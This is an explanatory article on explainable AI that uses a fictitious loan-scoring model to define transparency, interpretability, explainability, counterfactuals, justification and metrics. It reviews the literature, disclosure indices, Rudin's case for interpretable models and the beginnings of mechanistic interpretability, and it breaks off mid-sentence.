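# Transparency, interpretability, explainability, counterfactuals, justification and metrics as parts of AI explainability

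## Six questions about one refused loan

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of this research concerns machine-learning models, which are mathematical procedures whose details a computer has worked out from data. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, and some courts use them in bail decisions.

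People who ask for such a system to be "explainable" may want any of six things, listed here with their usual names: information about the system (transparency), a model they can follow (interpretability), an account of a particular output (explainability), a statement of what would have changed that output (counterfactual explanation), reasons why the output is defensible (justification), or a measurement of how good any of these is (metrics). For example, a bank that refuses a loan can provide one of these without providing the others.

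### The loan model

A model takes inputs, combines them using numbers called parameters, and returns an output. In machine learning, a computer sets the parameters through training, adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of past cases as closely as possible. For a bank, the past cases would be old loans that ended in repayment or default. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while the bank uses the model on new applicants.

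Suppose a bank uses three inputs: yearly income in thousands, debt as a percentage of yearly income (the debt ratio), and the number of missed payments. The model computes a score, s:

s = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

The parameters are the starting value of −1 and the three weights, 0.05, −0.04 and −0.8. A further formula turns the score into an estimated probability of repayment:

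probability = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and higher scores bring the probability closer to 1. The bank grants the loan when s is 0 or more. Somebody at the bank chose that cut-off; it did not come from training. The model is a logistic regression, a type lenders have used for decades. The numbers here are fictitious.

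Applicant A has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and one missed payment. The score is −1 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −1.0, which gives a repayment probability of about 0.27, and the bank refuses the loan.

Each parameter in this model has a meaning a person can put into words. An extra thousand of yearly income adds 0.05 to the score and a missed payment subtracts 0.8, so one missed payment offsets 16,000 of income.

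### Black boxes

A bank might instead use a neural network with millions of parameters. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations, each working on the results of the one before. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes one that the digital bank Nubank built to predict credit default. It processes a customer's transactions in sequence, with each transaction converted into a short string of codes for whether money came in or went out, which of 21 size bands the amount falls in, the month, the day, the weekday and fragments of the written description. Nubank first trains the network to predict the next code in these histories, then tunes it to predict default, using a table of more conventional inputs as well. Nubank runs it for all customers in a market of more than 100 million users.

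The network improved on the earlier method by 1.25% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers against safe ones. On a loan book of that size, even a small gain is worth a lot of money. *PRAGMA* (2026) presents a family of models from the digital bank Revolut that range from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones did much better at credit scoring. In networks like these, no single number has the same role as −0.8 in the loan model.

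Such a system is commonly called a black box. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe a black box as a system whose workings are opaque to the observer, who can see only its inputs and outputs. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, they say a system may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex for any human to understand. The loan model would be a black box to applicant A if the bank kept its formula private, even though it has only four parameters. Publishing all the parameters of a billion-parameter network would end the secrecy, but the network would still be too complex to understand.

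Sokol and Flach argue that complexity is also a matter of degree. Their example is the decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the input that ends in a prediction. Most people can read a small tree, but they lose the ability to reason about it as it grows, even though every branch is still visible. Experts also disagree about where to draw the line between interpretable models and black boxes, even for models in everyday use. Much of the credit industry relies on boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many decision trees. Braithwaite and colleagues call that approach "relatively interpretable", but Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) class the same kind of model as a black box in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.

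In a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Jung and Bracke (2019) describe training a machine-learning model of default on data from 6 million UK mortgages and comparing it with a simple linear model. When they plotted predicted risk against the mortgage's interest rate, the linear model produced a straight line and the machine-learning model produced scattered dots that went up and down. Anyone can extend the line to an interest rate of 10%, which is outside the range of the data, but a bank would have to test the machine-learning model to find out what it predicts there. Still, the most important inputs were mostly the same in both models, so an opaque model does not always rely on unfamiliar factors.

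The people who run these systems often do not fully understand them either. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of the firms surveyed were already using AI. According to the trade association techUK (2024), 46% of respondents to the survey reported that they only partly understood the AI they used.

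### From expert systems to explainable AI

Programs were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on infections using if–then rules collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how physicians could question it. When the program requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed, in English, the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion that the missing fact would support. Typing HOW showed the origin of an established fact, which might be another rule or the physician's own earlier answer ("You said so"). *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the feature began as a debugging aid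 and only later became a way to win physicians' acceptance. In the group's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations emerged as the most important requirement for such a program.

Printing a rule can serve as an explanation when a specialist supplied the rule, but a learned model has no such rules to print. Gunning and Aha describe the move to learned models in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, writing from inside DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The earlier rule-based systems could trace their steps, but they fell short of what users needed and handled real-world complexity badly. The learned models that replaced them performed far better but were opaque.

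Researchers were already trying to explain neural networks in the 1990s, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the abbreviation XAI to 2004. It became the name of a large field after DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016. Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of that interest in psychology. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists his contributions to the psychology group, made some forty years after he had worked on MYCIN. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the new wave a resurgence. He complains that most of its researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation and neglected what psychologists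 and philosophers had learned about how people explain things to one another.

### Who asks, and for what

An explanation that is good for one person can be useless to another. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role and uses a loan application as one of its cases. The developers want to understand the model well enough to improve it. The employee who types in applicant A's details needs to enter the right data and pass on a sensible answer. More senior staff, who set the policy that turns a risk estimate into a decision, want those decisions to be good. A wants to know why the loan was refused, either to challenge the decision or to get a better score next time.

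An earlier borrower whose records the bank used to train its model might also ask the bank to delete them, and would then want to know whether the deletion changes the model. If the model is a neural network, it stays the same until the bank retrains it.

Regulators need to check the system as a whole. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives several reasons. People cannot properly criticise a model's results if nobody can explain them, so discrimination or underpriced risk may go unnoticed. The paper also summarises guidance for insurance supervisors, according to which auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than customers do. Jung and Bracke divide questions about mortgages in a similar way. The customer asks what in their own case led to a high interest rate, the manager asks how the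 model works in general and how it differs from the old one, and the regulator may also want to know how it will behave in new conditions.

These wishes can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want applicants to understand the model too well, in case they game it. An applicant who knows exactly which figures raise the score can try to improve those figures without becoming more likely to repay.

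An applicant can also mean different things by "why". Martens and colleagues separate why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. The system refused applicant A because the inputs add up to −1.0 and the bank requires 0. The second question is about A's finances and habits, which the formula may get wrong. A model can predict well from signs that only accompany the causes of default, so applicant A may learn little about the real obstacles to repayment even from a perfectly accurate account of the model.

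### The six questions

How much of the system can each person see? Applicant A may have only a refusal letter, while the analyst who built the model can inspect the formula, the past loans used to build it, and the record of who chose the cut-off.

Can a person follow the calculation? Given the formula, A can redo the sum on paper and get −1.0, but nobody could do this for a model with a billion parameters.

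How does the bank explain the refusal? It might write that A's debts took 1.2 points off the score and the missed payment another 0.8. If the bank used a neural network, it would usually need a separate procedure to produce figures like these.

What would have changed the outcome? If A's income had been 60 instead of 40 and the other two inputs had stayed the same, the score would have been exactly 0 and A would have received the loan.

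Is the refusal defensible? The bank can't show that from the sum alone. It would have to argue that its formula predicts repayment and that it is fair to hold one missed payment against somebody.

How good are these answers? An auditor could compare the bank's letter with the formula, or test whether A can use the letter to predict how the bank would treat a second application.

| Term | Question about the refusal | Working definition |
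|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What can anyone see? | The extent to which information about a system (its data, design, parameters, operation and use) is open to a given party |
| Interpretability | Can a person follow it? | The extent to which a person can understand, from the model itself, how it turns inputs into outputs |
| Explainability | What account does the bank give? | The capacity to produce an account of a model's output or behaviour for a given audience, usually by an added method |
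| Counterfactual explanation | What would have changed it? | A statement of a change to the input that would have produced a different output |
| Justification | Is it defensible? | Reasons why an output, or the use of the system, is right or defensible, whether or not those reasons produced the output |
| Metric | How good are these answers? | A quantity used to measure one of the other five, such as how closely an explanation matches the model |

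These definitions are one choice among several, because authors use the words in conflicting ways. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking", that researchers often treat as interchangeable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the financial authorities that want banks to provide explainability have no commonly agreed definition of it.

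## Transparency: what information about the system is open, and to whom

A bank could make its loan model more transparent by publishing the formula, or by choosing a formula that people can follow. Writers on AI use "transparency" for both. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for information about how a system is designed, tested and governed. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses it for some understanding of how a model works. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, list seven definitions, from readable privacy policies to the details another laboratory would need to reproduce a result.

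The working definition of transparency given earlier is close to Mittelstadt's and concerns disclosure. Lipton's sense is closer to interpretability, but it is common in the technical literature and helps show what a person could do with a disclosed model.

### Transparency as a property of the model

Lipton looks for transparency at three levels: the whole model, its parts, and the procedure that trained it.

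A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan model is simulatable because reaching applicant A's result of −1.0 takes only three multiplications and a short sum. A network with a billion parameters, like Revolut's largest, needs roughly a billion multiplications for each item it processes. At one multiplication per second without stopping, a person would need about 32 years to process one item.

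Size matters more here than the type of model. If the loan model had 10,000 inputs, it would still be a weighted sum, but nobody could hold it in mind. A neural network with three inputs and two units in its middle layer has eleven parameters, and a person could work through it by hand. Lipton therefore denies that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature, and points out that a large one can be less transparent than a small neural network.

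Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan model, −0.8 is the effect of one missed payment. The inputs have to make sense too, so even a short formula would fail if its inputs were anonymous. Lipton also warns against reading too much into weights. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Likewise, the loan model's weight of 0.05 on income depends on the other inputs, and would probably change if the bank retrained the model without the debt ratio. In a large neural network, most of the intermediate numbers have no plain description. Nubank's input codes for dates and amounts are readable, but the network immediately converts each one into a list of learned numbers.

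Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best set of parameters. The same is true of the loan model if no input repeats information in the others and no weighted sum perfectly separates the repaid loans from the defaults. Two analysts who train it on the same records will then both get −0.8. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and can end up with different ones each time it is trained. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that such training would work on a new problem. He also noted that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

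Later papers use the three levels differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the bank renamed its inputs x, y and z without saying what they stood for, A could still do the sum but could not explain any part of it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines algorithmic transparency as the mathematical path from input to output being open to scrutiny. A huge network with published parameters could meet that definition but not Lipton's.

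The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides the subject differently in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, which covers scientific software in general, including climate models. She sets aside secrecy and the difficulties of untrained readers, and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that skilled people can have about a system when they have full access to it.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the loan formula has this. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. The bank's software might round the debt ratio or treat a blank field as zero, and neither would be visible in the formula. In Creel's example from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors their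 colleagues had missed.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data that balloon-borne telescopes collect, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. In the loan case, suppose a clerk typed 40 when A's income was 60, and the bank would have granted the loan with the right figure. The formula and the code could both be correct, and only a record of this calculation's inputs would reveal the mistake.

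Creel argues that a system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Engineers know the training procedure for a neural network, and in a small network they can trace how every unit responds to an input. But they lack functional transparency, because they don't know how the trained network arrives at its classifications or how much each unit contributes. They could still get a good deal of run transparency by logging every input and every piece of hardware.

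She also objects to simulatability as a test, because tracing one calculation may reveal little about the rest. An applicant might answer five questions to follow their own branch through a decision tree and learn nothing about the thousands of other branches. The loan model doesn't have this problem because it applies the same calculation to every applicant.

### What organisations disclose

None of this helps applicant A if the bank discloses nothing. Developers have several standard ways of disclosing information, which differ in what they let a reader check.

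| Form of disclosure | What it contains | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | How somebody produced a dataset, and the uses it suits | Whether the data fit a given purpose |
| Model card | A model's intended uses and its known limits | Whether somebody is using the model outside those limits |
| System card | For a large AI model, usually the tests before release, the risks considered and the safeguards | Which risks the company tested for, and what it reports doing about them |
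| Published weights | The trained parameters, which anyone can download | How the model behaves on inputs of the reader's choice |

For the loan model, dataset documentation might state which years the past loans came from and how many of the borrowers had incomes like A's. It should also state that the bank cannot know whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model card might warn against using the formula for mortgages. The three kinds of document consist mostly of the organisation's own statements, so a reader has to trust them or find other evidence. If A has the formula's weights, A can calculate the result without relying on those statements.

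Mei and colleagues point out that requiring disclosure does not ensure that the contents are useful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the mix of human reviewers and automated systems that enforced its usage rules, and the penalties, which ranged from warnings to bans. Its system card for the later o3 model had much less on enforcement.

Published weights also do not show what data the developer used, and nobody can repeat the training without the data and the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none included the "data recipe" that the definition requires. But Mozilla also mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

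### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic attempt to measure disclosure covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third edition of the index, scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

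The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on their own practices. The team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people then scored each indicator independently. The companies could challenge the results or supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
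|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | slight fall |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | new |
| xAI | 14 | new |

The mean was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures are not directly comparable because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. The 2025 mean also includes four new companies, which average 21.5. Without them, it would be 49.

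Some companies, however, withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data came to 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed the same facts in 2025. Meta did not publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

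Companies disclose most about matters that affect their customers directly. Every company publishes its terms of use and a log of changes to the model. The average score for disclosing properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, is only 15%. Twelve of the thirteen companies publish test results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability and how much comes from test questions that were in the training data.

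The index's scorers worked from companies' reports and public documents, so a false statement could earn a point if nobody noticed. A company earns a point for disclosing a safety policy whether or not the policy is good. Publishing terms of use counts as much as releasing the weights, and a company can sometimes score by stating that a supplier holds the information. Companies that wrote their own reports average 54, while the rest average 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the unpublished information those companies supplied, so the scores partly reflect willingness to cooperate with the index. The indicators also do not measure whether anyone understands the disclosures.

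### Openness without understanding

IBM scored its 95 points with Granite 3.3, a language model whose weights anyone can download. IBM discloses its data sources and energy use, and puts the cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about 10 million dollars. Readers can learn more about how Granite was made than they can for any other model in the index. But it is still a neural network with billions of parameters, too many for anyone to follow.

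*Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, objects to equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it. Creel similarly argues that a program people could follow "in principle" is opaque in practice if checking every step would take longer than a human lifetime.

Applicant A would get little from downloading a model, but openness still has value for people with the right skills and equipment. They can run the model on thousands of test cases, alter it, and experiment on its internal calculations.

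A system can also be easy to follow but still closed, as the loan model would be if the bank kept its formula a trade secret. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. That choice helps the company's analysts even if borrowers never see the weights.

Simple formulas are hard to keep secret from anyone who can test them freely. Suppose the bank reported exact scores. A's application scores −1.0, and the same application with an income of 41 scores −0.95, so the weight on income is 0.05. Two more applications, each changing one other input, would reveal the remaining weights, and the applicant could then calculate the starting value. A bank that answers only yes or no reveals much less with each answer.

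### Whether transparency can be measured objectively

Arguably, transparency in the sense of disclosure is the only one of these notions that anyone can measure objectively. An auditor can check whether a model's weights are available for download without asking for anyone's opinion. The two scorers for the index agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgments. By contrast, *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability or decomposability. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates of a model's output were from the real output, while the 2020 paper counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Such results depend on who takes the test and how much time they have.

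Disclosure is easier to check than understanding, but it isn't the only thing that can be checked objectively. Anyone with the formula can verify that A would have received the loan with an income of 60. Measuring disclosure also requires judgment, because somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. In earlier editions of the index, a company could earn a point for describing capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". The team decided that this was not useful and tightened the rule, so scores under the new rule measure something slightly different.

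Mei and colleagues object on more basic grounds that ideal transparency enables people to decide for themselves whether a system deserves their trust. The information must therefore be true, suit the person who receives it, and help explain what that person has seen the system do. A privacy notice in legal jargon discloses a great deal, yet people may accept it without understanding it, or wrongly believe that it gives them control. Too much information can also overwhelm people and lower their trust. On this view, sending A a file of 8 billion numbers would not count as transparency towards A.

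Part of the disagreement is about what transparency means. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that people may mean a property of an AI system or the state of somebody's knowledge. A checklist can measure what an organisation has released, but only testing the people who receive the information can show whether it was useful to them. They may do badly on such a test even when the organisation has released everything on the checklist. This is a good reason not to treat a high disclosure score as evidence of understanding. It is a less persuasive reason to change the definition of transparency, because a regulator may need to know what a bank has released before asking who can use it.

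### The costs of disclosure

The most obvious drawback of transparency for a bank is the loss of borrowers' privacy. The bank's training data consist of their incomes, debts and missed payments. Publishing those records would let outsiders check how the bank arrived at −0.8, but it would also expose the borrowers. Documentation that describes the data in general terms avoids most of this harm but allows only much weaker checks.

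Companies more often cite trade secrets. On 27 of the index's 100 indicators, Anthropic said it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods, and that information about training data could help attackers plant harmful material in that data. Wan and colleagues add motives that companies have less reason to advertise: disclosing data sources can invite copyright claims, and disclosing risks can increase legal liability.

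IBM disclosed nearly everything on the list and remains in business, so the drawbacks of disclosure are not always prohibitive. But its customers are mainly other companies, which may demand such information before they buy. Estimates suggest that the companies using the most computing power disclose the least about it, and they may have more to lose. The security argument also doesn't apply equally to all information. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they withhold other information, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point for that item.

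Gaming is a particular problem for simple models, because people can act on what they learn about them. Lipton describes how American borrowers improve the debt ratio in their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. Applicant A could similarly game the published loan formula by borrowing privately from a relative to pay off most of the recorded debt. This would lower A's debt ratio from 30 to 5 and raise the score by 1.0, to exactly 0, so the bank would grant the loan even though A would owe as much as before. If many applicants did this, the debt ratio would predict repayment less accurately.

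An organisation can reduce all these drawbacks by disclosing information only to selected people, such as auditors or a regulator, and some laws require this. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly favour private disclosure. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure cannot by itself create the trust and accountability that come from public information. A regulator who sees the loan formula may well discover that it treats a group of applicants unfairly, but is much less likely to notice that a clerk mistyped A's income. A could spot that error at once if the bank sent A the figures it had used.

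## Interpretability: whether a person can follow the model itself

A copy of the bank's formula is only useful to applicant A if A can follow it. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to follow from the start, mostly for decisions about loans, bail and medical risk. Others take an existing neural network and try to discover how it works, which they call mechanistic interpretability. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable model in its glossary as one that developers and domain experts can understand directly. It defines mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to identify how a network's components work together, and the resulting description may itself be complex.

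### Scorecards, rules and curves

A scorecard is a short list of conditions, each worth a whole number of points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a five-item scorecard that estimates the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. For example, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a total of 1 means 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. These percentages follow the same curve that turns A's score of −1.0 into a probability of 0.27, but the user only has to add up a few small numbers and look up the total.

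A rule list is a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, like a decision tree with a single long branch. A bank could refuse anyone with two or more missed payments, then refuse anyone with an income below 50 and a debt ratio above 25, and grant all other applications. The bank would refuse A under the second rule.

Additive models give each input its own curve and add up the results. The loan model is the simplest kind because all its curves are straight lines, so an extra thousand of income adds 0.05 to the score whether the applicant earns 20,000 or 200,000. In a more flexible version, the score might rise steeply up to an income of 60,000 and hardly at all after that. Such a curve might have no short formula, but an analyst could still read the effect of A's income off a graph.

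These models look handmade, but a computer can work them out from data. One method that Rudin describes searches for the rule list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is a number that the analyst chooses. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is worth having only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem because there are so many possible lists. Ordinary methods for building trees add one condition at a time and never check the alternatives, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do.

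### When the weights mislead

People can misread even a simple weight, such as the loan model's −0.04 on the debt ratio, when two inputs overlap. Suppose the bank adds a fourth input, monthly repayments as a percentage of monthly income, which was exactly half the debt ratio for every past borrower. Many pairs of weights for the two inputs would then fit the past loans equally well.

| Weight on debt ratio | Weight on repayments | Combined effect for A (debt ratio 30, repayments 15) |
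|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0 | −1.2 |
| −0.02 | −0.04 | −1.2 |
| +0.02 | −0.12 | −1.2 |

Anyone who read each weight in the last pair separately would conclude that debt makes people more likely to repay. The pairs give different results only for applicants who don't fit the pattern. For example, an applicant with A's income, debt ratio and missed payment, but repayments of only 5, would be refused with a score of −1.0 using the first pair and get the loan with a score of 0.2 using the last.

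Real inputs seldom overlap perfectly, but a strong correlation can be enough to make a model's weights misleading. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) trained a model of apartment prices that put a negative weight on the total number of rooms. The weight corrected for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model counted separately, and did not mean that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper.

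A long formula is also hard to read, even if every weight makes sense. If A's score were the sum of 40 terms that each added 0.05 and 60 that each subtracted 0.05, it would still be −1.0. A could check the arithmetic, but no single term would be the reason for the refusal, since removing any one negative term would only raise the score to −0.95. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

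### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well, and that one usually does. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same argument. It adds that machine learning developed around tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a mistake does little harm, and that people then applied the same practices to decisions where even one mistake may be unacceptable.

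In Rudin's experience, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful, as they are in the loan model. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and DARPA announced its explainable AI programme with a graph on which the more accurate methods were harder to explain. Rudin points out that the graph had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

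In 2018 FICO held a credit-scoring contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. But COMPAS was designed by experts and is not a machine-learning model, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. The comparison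 is good evidence that courts don't need a long secret formula, but much weaker evidence that three rules can match the best neural network. The FICO contest is more relevant to that question.

Short models have practical advantages too. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A visible formula also lets people combine its result with facts it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If a loan officer learned that A's missed payment was the bank's own mistake, the officer could add back 0.8 and see that A would still fall short, at −0.2.

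Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. The Rashomon set, as she calls it, contains every model whose accuracy on a given dataset is within a small margin of the best. With limited data, no one can tell which of these models is right. If a model classifies about 80% of a bank's 10,000 test loans correctly, chance alone can easily move that figure by 0.4 percentage points, so the bank has little reason to prefer a model that scores 80.2% to one that scores 80.0%. When the set is large and its members differ a lot, it probably includes functions that a simple model can approximate well, so it often includes a simple model.

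Rudin presents this as an argument about what is likely. She suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, partly because very different algorithms so often perform about equally well. If many equally accurate models disagree about individual people, though, A's refusal may depend on which one the bank happened to pick. Rudin sees this variety mainly as an opportunity, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

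Nubank's network is a harder case because it works from long sequences of transactions, which nobody has reduced to a few meaningful inputs. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The comparison would at least show how much accuracy a bank gains by using a model nobody can follow.

### Whether people use clear models better

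Rudin's argument concerns the accuracy of the models. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a separate question: whether people make better decisions with a model they can read.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Participants saw either its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, or only the inputs and the prediction. In the first experiment, each of these four groups had about 250 people, and a fifth group worked without a model. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction in nearly every case, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

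The participants first guessed what the model would predict. People who could see the two-input formula came closest, as the researchers had expected. People who could see the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw no formula.

Participants then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. On ordinary apartments they would have done better to copy the model, but those who saw the short formula did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than those who saw the eight-input black box. The formula group reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely the groups followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller one.

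The last apartments were chosen to make the model err. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and greatly overestimated the price. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom error |
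|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people failed to notice the bathrooms because the formula overloaded them with information. The fourth experiment supports this, because a short warning removed the effect. The researchers suggest that people make their own estimate before they see the model's, and that the software hide the formula until somebody asks for it.

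The participants were members of the public doing a small paid task about one kind of property, and trained loan officers might behave differently. The results show that a short visible formula doesn't automatically make people good at catching its mistakes, but they don't undermine Rudin's claim about accuracy. The formula did help the researchers, who could see that it put a very high value on bathrooms and so knew which apartments to use as traps.

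### Images and language

Rudin's examples mostly involve tables of meaningful inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, and a rule about any one of them would be useless. For images, Rudin points to a neural network with an extra layer that works by comparison. During training, this layer picks out parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new picture, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, adds up the weighted similarities for each bird species, and chooses the species with the highest total. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, and a person can see which parts matched and how much each match counted.

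However, the network still uses ordinary layers to measure the similarity. A person can see that it matched two heads but cannot follow how it calculated their similarity, so only the last step of the calculation is visible.

Nobody has found a language model that converses like a modern chatbot and is short enough for a person to follow. The Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect one, because a model that answers questions about law, chemistry and history has to store an enormous number of facts, and a rule list containing them all would be as hard to follow as a network. A bank can replace a black-box credit model with a scorecard, but a language model has no known substitute of that kind, so anyone who wants to understand one has to study the network itself.

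### Taking a trained network apart

A neuron in a network computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Researchers can collect the inputs that make a neuron most active and look for what they have in common. The results were often confusing. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations.

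If this is right, researchers have to separate the combinations before they can study them. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. They run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations in one layer. The autoencoder then learns a long list of patterns, called features, and tries to rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. Its training minimises

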